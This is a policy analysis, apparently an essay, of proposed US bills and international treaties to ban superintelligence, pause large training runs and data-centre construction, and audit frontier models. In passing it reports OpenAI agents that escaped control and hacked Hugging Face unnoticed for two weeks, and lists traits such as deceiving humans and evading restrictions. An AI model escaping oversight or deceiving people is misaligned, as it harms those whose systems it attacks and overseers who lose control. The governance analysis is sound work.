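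The first definition seems to have changed during September. The sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the summary's wording would have covered a product already on sale. Press reports of the introduced bill use "beats" or "exceeds", so a model that only equals people should now fall outside the first definition.

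This helps less than it seems to, because the result depends on which people the model has to beat. Suppose testers give a model 100 cognitive tasks, and it beats the average adult at 85 of them but a specialist in the relevant field at only 30. It would count as a superintelligence when compared with average adults but fall far short when compared with specialists. The reported wording doesn't settle which comparison to use or who would choose the tasks. The best current models very plausibly beat the average adult at most written tasks, so on a loose reading the permanent ban could already apply to them.

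Nobody can safely test the second definition directly. Evaluators would have to infer whether a system meets it from narrower abilities, such as hacking or avoiding shutdown, and they would probably disagree. The early summary also included "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, which a lawyer might stretch to cover a large propaganda campaign.

### The precursor traits

Much of the bill's force comes from a less publicised provision. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.

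The bill lists six traits. They include these abilities, the first two from Reason's account and the others from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026):

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
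- modifying its own functions

Current models appear to have several of these capabilities. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites companies' reports on how they use AI in their own research. Anthropic said in August that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days to complete.

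The bill covers models that "greatly accelerate" research as well as those that "automate" it. A company could reasonably argue that "automate" means automating the whole process, and that 26% is a long way from that. But METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, would make it hard to deny that AI is greatly accelerating the research.

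Deceiving humans may be the broadest trait. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing scam email or bluff in a game, so if the capacity to deceive is enough, the ban could cover models far weaker than those that worry Sanders and Casar. A coding agent that can rewrite the software it runs on might count as modifying its own functions, although Stan describes that trait only as a warning sign.

Read literally, the bill would probably outlaw every leading model on sale today. Casar seems to want something narrower. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But it is hard to see how a company could build a new frontier model with none of the six traits, so the ban on those traits could keep frontier development illegal even after the bill's temporary pause ended.

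The sponsors may answer that the government would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removal might work for some knowledge about weapons, but it looks much harder for hacking, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

Testing also poses a problem. A company usually discovers what a model can do after training it, so by the time it found a banned trait, it would already possess a banned system. Companies would therefore have a reason not to look too closely unless the law protected those that reported such traits promptly.

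### The pause and the new department

The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to CSIS, around 18 models were above that level in May. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

This gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president could end it early by filling the department quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty. Large agencies also nearly always have vacancies, so "fully staffed" is a strange test. Requiring a particular set of safety rules, with a deadline for writing them, would give the pause a clearer end.

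After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This licensing system would begin before training, unlike anything now in force in the US or the EU. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, take advice from a board of experts and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

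The penalties are far heavier than those in any law or bill described so far. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also force companies to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". By comparison, a first violation of California's SB 53 costs a company at most $1 million.

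Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Covering it makes sense here, because few companies would deliberately build a system that could overthrow the government, but several might risk doing so. However, recklessness requires knowing what the risk is, and an engineer training a coding model, unlike someone building a nuclear bomb, may have no idea whether the result will count as "greatly" accelerating research. A definition that loose makes a sentence of twenty years in prison hard to justify.

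Officials might also hesitate to dissolve one of the largest AI companies for anything short of a disaster, because many businesses depend on them. A range of smaller penalties would be easier to use.

The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The early summary also mentions coordination with allies and export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on any agreement, and Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without one.

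### Arguments over the ban

The sponsors argue mainly that companies have lost control of their models and won't restrain themselves. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the AI agents that escaped at OpenAI and points out that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar says that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

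The announcement also cites promises by three companies. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors said none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some training, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model. But both acted voluntarily, which is Casar's real complaint. He told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

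The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, responding to the September announcement before the bill's text was out, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. This is a weak objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, because most of those benefits don't obviously require AI that beats people at nearly everything. It is a much better objection to the ban on precursor traits, which could take away models that scientists already use.

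Reason magazine's criticism of the bill's definitions is much stronger than its complaint that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. Any preventive law restricts things before they cause harm. Governments license nuclear reactors before they operate, for example, and if superintelligence could do irreversible harm, a law that only punished harm afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

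Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI-risk campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two lawmakers deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### The narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November Casar began to emphasise a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a really important priority in the next Congress and might even win Republican support. He apparently has a temporary ban in mind, lasting "until we have better control on the situation".

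Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported in September that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was introducing broad legislation on the AI industry that included a temporary ban on recursive AI.

Casar has not explained in detail how his ban would work. When an interviewer asked, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill clarifies little because, as Reason notes, it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The nearest thing to a definition is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating research.

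A pared-down bill would have to ban either a kind of model or a kind of work. The existing bill bans models that can speed up AI research. Any good coding model can do this to some extent, so such a ban would take the model away from hospitals and banks as well as AI labs. Banning the work would let customers keep the model but stop the company from using it to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's compute cap both restrict the work.

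Congress would also have to decide how much automation to allow. If the law banned only research with no people involved, a company could avoid the ban by having one employee click "approve". A ban on any AI help would forbid even routine coding assistance. A limit on the share of research done with only high-level supervision would fall between the two. Anthropic already reports such a figure, but the company decides what counts as high-level supervision. A regulator would need a stricter definition and access to the records.

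The pace of change is another difficulty for Congress, which rarely passes a major law in the five months it took Anthropic's share to rise from 1% to 26%. A limit that looked comfortably high when a committee began work on it could be well below normal practice by the final vote.

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders's other bill, S. 4214, is older and more specific. He introduced it in March 2026 and announced the plan with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop both the construction and the "upgrading" of AI data centres. Work could not "commence or proceed", so the ban would cover half-built sites as well as planned ones.

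The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that someone uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second is that the site's power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Twenty megawatts would supply 1,000 racks at 20 kilowatts each if all the power went to them.

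The second test is useful because a company could not avoid the law by claiming that a new building was for something else. It would also cover some buildings unrelated to frontier AI, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective
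- workers share in the economic gains, including through policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs
- new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre
- data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs

At least one of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. That clause matters most legally, because a later Congress can repeal an earlier law without meeting its conditions. The full list would be politically hard to satisfy, and only the first item deals directly with dangerous AI. A dispute over electricity costs could therefore prolong the moratorium long after Congress had set up a good safety regime.

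The sponsors have a simpler purpose, which is to buy time for strong federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders says Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI.

The bill's findings quote several AI executives in support of a slowdown, but two of the quotations are conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill's moratorium has no such condition and would start regardless of what other countries do.

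The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill with subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. The bill names no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway. The secretary would also publish a report every three months on each data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances, wages and jobs. The reports wouldn't have to include how many chips a site has or what companies train there, so they would be little help in enforcing a limit on training, apart from the clue that energy use provides.

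### Why stopping construction doesn't stop training

A company could obey the moratorium and still train a much bigger model. Suppose it owns a million chips and used 100,000 of them for three months to train its last model. It could now use 500,000 of the same chips for six months:

increase in training compute = (500,000 ÷ 100,000) × (6 ÷ 3) = 10

That is ten times the training compute without any new buildings. The company would have to take chips from its customers or its other research, but the moratorium would not prevent that. A shortage of chips might even push companies to favour research over customers, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project's cap is meant to achieve.

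Epoch AI's September ranking put the biggest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts of computing power load, nearly 50 times the bill's 20-megawatt threshold. The bill would still let it operate as before.

Whether companies could fit newer chips in old buildings depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old racks with much faster ones would probably count as upgrading, while swapping a broken chip for an identical one probably wouldn't. Lawyers could dispute many cases in between, and companies could gain computing power during those disputes.

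Over a longer period, a freeze could still slow AI a good deal. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the total computing power of all AI chips sold would also double roughly every nine months. If the whole world stopped adding chips, companies would have about half the computing power they otherwise would after nine months, and about a quarter after 18 months.

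The bill covers only construction in the US, so companies could try to build elsewhere. To prevent this, it would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country.

To qualify, a country would need laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass on product approval, workers and data centres. It would not need a moratorium of its own, so it could keep building data centres. Hardly any countries would qualify at first, because few have laws on all these subjects, and the US would not yet have them either. The rule would cut off close allies along with rivals, though it could also give them a reason to adopt matching laws.

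Even a strict export ban would restrict only the movement of hardware, so an American company could still remotely rent computing power in a data centre that already exists abroad. Foreign companies could also buy chips from makers outside the reach of US export law.

A halt on large training runs would stop the biggest new models immediately, but companies could keep installing chips and use them all once the halt ended. A freeze on data centre construction would do little in the first few months, but would then leave less unused capacity for a sudden race. The two would work better together than alone, although the freeze would also limit harmless uses of AI unrelated to the frontier.

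### Support and prospects

Cappelletti (2026) says in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the superintelligence bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump is also an obstacle. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win.

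The superintelligence bill has some supporters inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though neither company has gone as far. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path.

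Support in Congress for the two bills comes mainly from progressives. Sanders introduced S. 4214 with no cosponsors, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans have sponsored other restrictions on AI, including Josh Hawley's testing bill and John Kennedy's kill switch bill, so Casar could plausibly win some of them over to a narrower ban, as he hopes to. A ban on one research practice would also be a much smaller concession for them than a new cabinet department or union rules for data centres.

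Sanders said in September that the American people must decide AI's future, but the announcement cites no poll on the ban. The results of such a poll would depend heavily on its wording. Someone might support banning "AI that could destroy humanity" but oppose banning the coding assistant they use at work, and the bill's list of traits could ban both.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

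## A draft treaty to halt large training runs

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct US officials to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but it doesn't specify what those agreements should contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, drafted a possible text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs, put most AI chips under inspection and stop some AI research. The researchers don't expect companies to work out how to align superintelligence before they build it, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which could last for decades.

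The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like the second definition in Sanders's bill. Nobody can safely test for that, so the coalition would assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors could then enforce the ban by counting operations, without judging what a model might be able to do.

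### The limits on training

Article IV sets these limits, which the coalition could later change:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission in advance.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the US state laws. xAI used about 500 times the ban's starting level to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Like Heim and Koessler, they use compute only as a stand-in for capability. They think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

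People could keep using models that already exist, many of which have publicly available weights that no government can recall. The limit on further training is meant to stop companies from making these models much more powerful. Even fine-tuning at the old rate of about 1% of training compute would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model like Grok 4, fifty times what the draft allows. A company could make only small adjustments to such a model.

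The limits apply to each training run, and the articles include no rule for counting several runs on the same model. A developer could train a model in a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, nearly 10^24 in total, without needing permission. Negotiators could fix this by applying the limits to a model's total training compute across all runs.

Before a run that needs permission, the developer must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff can then monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the work if they see something worrying. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds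 It, Everyone Dies*, was more lenient and treated a run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

### Why the chip limit is sixteen

The training limits would mean little if people could train models on chips that nobody knew about. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a registered and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab.

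The choice of 16 depends on how long training takes, which is the training compute divided by the cluster's useful speed. An H100 has a top speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run gets about 40% of that, each chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then reach the ban in about a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

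Sixteen chips would reach the lower limit in less than three weeks:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days

They would need a hundred times as long, about five years, to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed, or about 10^15 operations per second per chip. They call this assumption realistic but optimistic.

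| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 per second | 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 per second | 10^22 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions | 10^24 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 1 day | 117 days |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 7 days | 2 years |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore do a run that needs permission without asking for it, but would need two to five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at the 10^22 scale have so far seemed harmless. At the other end of the table, a data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the banned level within hours. Monthly inspections would be no use there, so the draft provides for continuous monitoring.

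A cheat could also split the work between several small sites. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips, if they worked together without losing speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks to six months. This would still be illegal, because the draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together on the same job, wherever they are. But small sites are harder to find, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training across many locations.

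### Registering and gathering the chips

Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the limit and put them in declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

The chips could remain privately owned. Most large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors added. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

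The draft's appendix suggests that governments would miss the 120-day deadline. According to its estimates, they would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters, of between 16 and 100 chips, would take until the second year. The delay wouldn't be very dangerous, because these clusters are slow, but if nearly every country missed the deadline, any government that wanted to leave the treaty would have an excuse.

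Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country builds up a stockpile for a sudden race.

### Why the draft restricts research as well

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall to about five after a year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather restrict research into better algorithms.

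Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The authors also worry that someone might find a completely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips, and then registering chips would not help much.

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, including work on:

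- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training spread over many sites, or designed to get around the compute limits
- more powerful or efficient AI chips
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips

Officials would either ban each kind of restricted research or allow it under monitoring. Member states could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

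To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical.

They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that the restrictions can be fairly narrow and that governments have done similar things before. Since 1946, for example, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

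I don't think that precedent is very reassuring, and the authors acknowledge part of the problem themselves.

US courts have not settled whether the secrecy rule violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI knowledge is also far more widespread than nuclear knowledge was in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, know at least the technical basics of AI. A ban on publishing and teaching would affect many more people than the few hundred who matter most.

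The restrictions might also hold back safety research. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the similar plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the boundary between safety research and capability research is thin. Someone who works out how a model reasons internally may also learn how to make it reason better. The draft restricts only work that materially advances AI towards superintelligence, so a lot of safety research should stay legal. But Article VIII has no general exemption for it, which is a serious gap in a treaty meant to buy time for that research. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

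### Models that can already do research

The draft limits the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones because its authors judged, in August 2025, that running existing models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would also have to control how people use models, which would require more invasive measures.

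That point may have arrived, given how much of Anthropic's research its models now do. The draft would let people keep running these models but not use them for banned research. To enforce that, inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on, which is much harder than checking whether chips are training a new model.

In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still call the proposal "technically sufficient" if governments adopt it today, but warn that further AI progress could weaken it. MIRI's summary keeps the same thresholds. The claim that the proposal is sufficient now looks too optimistic without stricter controls on the use of existing models.

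### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster covered or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Neither country could loosen the limits alone, but either could undo an emergency tightening by withholding its approval. That veto matters because the limits would have to become stricter if algorithms kept improving.

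The earlier version on the book's website shared power more widely, through a 15-member council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and mostly decided by majority vote. A council of two can act faster and better reflects who leads in AI, but a British or Indian developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors from two foreign powers. Its government would also have no vote on amendments, although the proposal leaves room for more countries to join the council.

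A country that suspected a secret project could ask for a short-notice inspection, but both council members, the United States and China, would have to agree. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, a protection other countries would not have.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, since the agreement would centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. They reply that the current path is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is an odd argument for them to make, as they doubt that anyone will align one in time. It works better against critics who expect alignment to be easy, since those critics should worry about who will be in control. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have less reason to accept monitoring that would begin at once. Scher and colleagues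 suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards, but they don't develop these in detail.

### States that refuse or leave

The authors estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore needs to include nearly every country with the means to build frontier AI.

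Members could own AI chips and use them under monitoring. By default, they would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the coalition, though outsiders could rent monitored chips remotely. A country that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is disputed. It already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

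A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It is hard to imagine the US or China complying. The authors note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as letting the US and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's data centres, but leave these out of the draft.

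### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date, and its articles list no conditions for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest having strong controls against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

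Since both council members would have to agree to any amendment, the halt would continue by default. That makes it much harder to undermine than the pause in Sanders's bill, which a president could end alone. But if one country became convinced that it had solved alignment, the other could hold it back indefinitely, which might tempt the first country to cheat. Clearer conditions for ending the halt would reduce that risk, even if officials still had to use their judgement.

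The paper says a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. It also rejects relying on a short pause and handing alignment research over to AI, because early systems might be too weak to solve the hardest problems and stronger ones might not be trustworthy enough to use. Amodei, by contrast, thinks an extra year or two could help a great deal.

A longer halt would also mean greater losses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would miss out on useful AI, that companies and financial markets would suffer and that the US would give up its technological lead. But people could keep using today's models, and officials could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. That would preserve a lot of the benefits for the first few years. After a decade, the losses could be much larger, especially in fields where the best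 tool would have been a better general-purpose model. An exemption for medical AI might not help a medical researcher who needs such a model.

### The 2023 treaty and the call of June 2026

The ban at 10^24 FLOP comes from an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which included the same figure in a treaty Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), recommended that the US and Britain first adopt national compute caps.

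The two drafts share a number but differ in most other ways:

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Rules for smaller models | Safeguards required from 10^21 FLOP | Permission required from 10^22 FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | Possession and use forbidden | Use allowed, with a limit on further training |
| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Register and monitor clusters above 16 H100s |
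| Research | No ban on better algorithms | Restrictions on general AI and AI chip research |
| Who runs it | An agency still to be negotiated | A council that starts with the US and China |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | 12 months, with chips handed over or disabled |

The earlier treaty was stricter about existing models. Read literally, it would have banned possession of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 draft is easier to accept on this point, but it therefore has to deal with capable models that remain in use.

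The 2023 treaty was clearer about how the ban could end. The new agency could lift the ban if there was "compelling evidence" that the agency could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The countries would also meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which they were expected to lower as algorithms improved. The treaty would have taken effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither was a leader in AI.

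The main additions in 2025 are the controls on chips and research. Miotti's treaty left most of the inspection system to later negotiations and had no way to slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken its compute limit. The MIRI draft is meant to solve both problems, but it requires much more intrusive powers.

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep people in control of advanced AI. His essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for the US to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. It appeared on 24 June 2026 as a guest post in *Persuasion*, the online magazine that carries Francis Fukuyama's column. This time he proposes no compute threshold. Countries would verify one another's compliance and respond to countries outside the agreement with measures such as export controls, sanctions and intelligence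 cooperation.

He argues that such a treaty is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and satellites can detect large data centres. Some sceptics think rival powers will never cooperate. He replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect a total ban to hold. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If one superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, as they believe, an AI treaty would have to stop everyone from building one.

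In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and outline a gradual way to reach it. The US and China could begin by promising not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or elections. Next they would exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

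## Treaties that let development continue under audit

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run above its limit, however careful the developer had been. Other researchers propose allowing large runs as long as inspectors are satisfied with the model and the company developing it. That would restrict developers much less, but inspectors would have to work out which models are too dangerous to develop further.

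### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, first proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in 2024, according to its *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and then worked out the treaty's main provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

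The treaty would regulate models above a compute threshold but doesn't specify the threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the UK and Japan, would set and revise it and decide which compute counts. They could also add other measures. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the US and China would have to join for it to work.

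Leaving out the numerical threshold lets the institutes respond to better algorithms without renegotiating the treaty. But governments would sign without knowing which models they had agreed to regulate, so the argument over the threshold would probably continue at the institutes.

Above the threshold, developers would face three kinds of audit:

| Audit | What the auditors examine | Who does it |
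|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether people could lose control of the model | Safety institutes or other public bodies |
| Information security | Protection of the weights, code and training data against theft | Accredited private firms |
| Governance | Procedures for managing risk, and the company's safety culture | Accredited private firms |

Model auditors would have more access than an ordinary user. They might examine the model's weights and internal activity, or train it further to see what it can be made to do. They would test it during development, at intervals the safety institutes approve, so a bad result could stop development before the model was finished. The institutes could also ask for a safety case.

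Scholefield and colleagues take the idea of a safety culture from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear sites, reads their documents and interviews staff to find out how seriously they take safety. An AI auditor would do something similar and judge whether the company's procedures are good enough. The Illinois auditors won't make that judgment.

If the safety institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or some other malfunction, member states must make sure that its development pauses. Only governments can enforce the institutes' decision.

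Scholefield and colleagues don't attach a separate penalty to the other two audits. A company could apparently fail its security audit and keep training, unless the institutes decided that the weak security made the model itself an unacceptable risk. That is a serious gap, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards that had satisfied the model auditors. Scholefield and colleagues also don't say how a pause ends, though presumably the developer would fix the problem and ask for another test.

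A further difficulty is that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. American and Chinese officials would probably each judge their own country's models, and both would be under pressure not to hold back their country's best company.

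### Where the earlier proposals agree and disagree

Scholefield and colleagues found broad support for compute thresholds among proposals published since 2023, partly because governments can deny computing power to people who break the rules. They also found agreement that the thresholds need regular revision and that model tests need to be supplemented with checks on security and governance.

The proposed compute thresholds vary widely. Miotti and Wasil would begin regulating at 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI would begin at 10^25, which is 10,000 times higher. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, that gap equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress.

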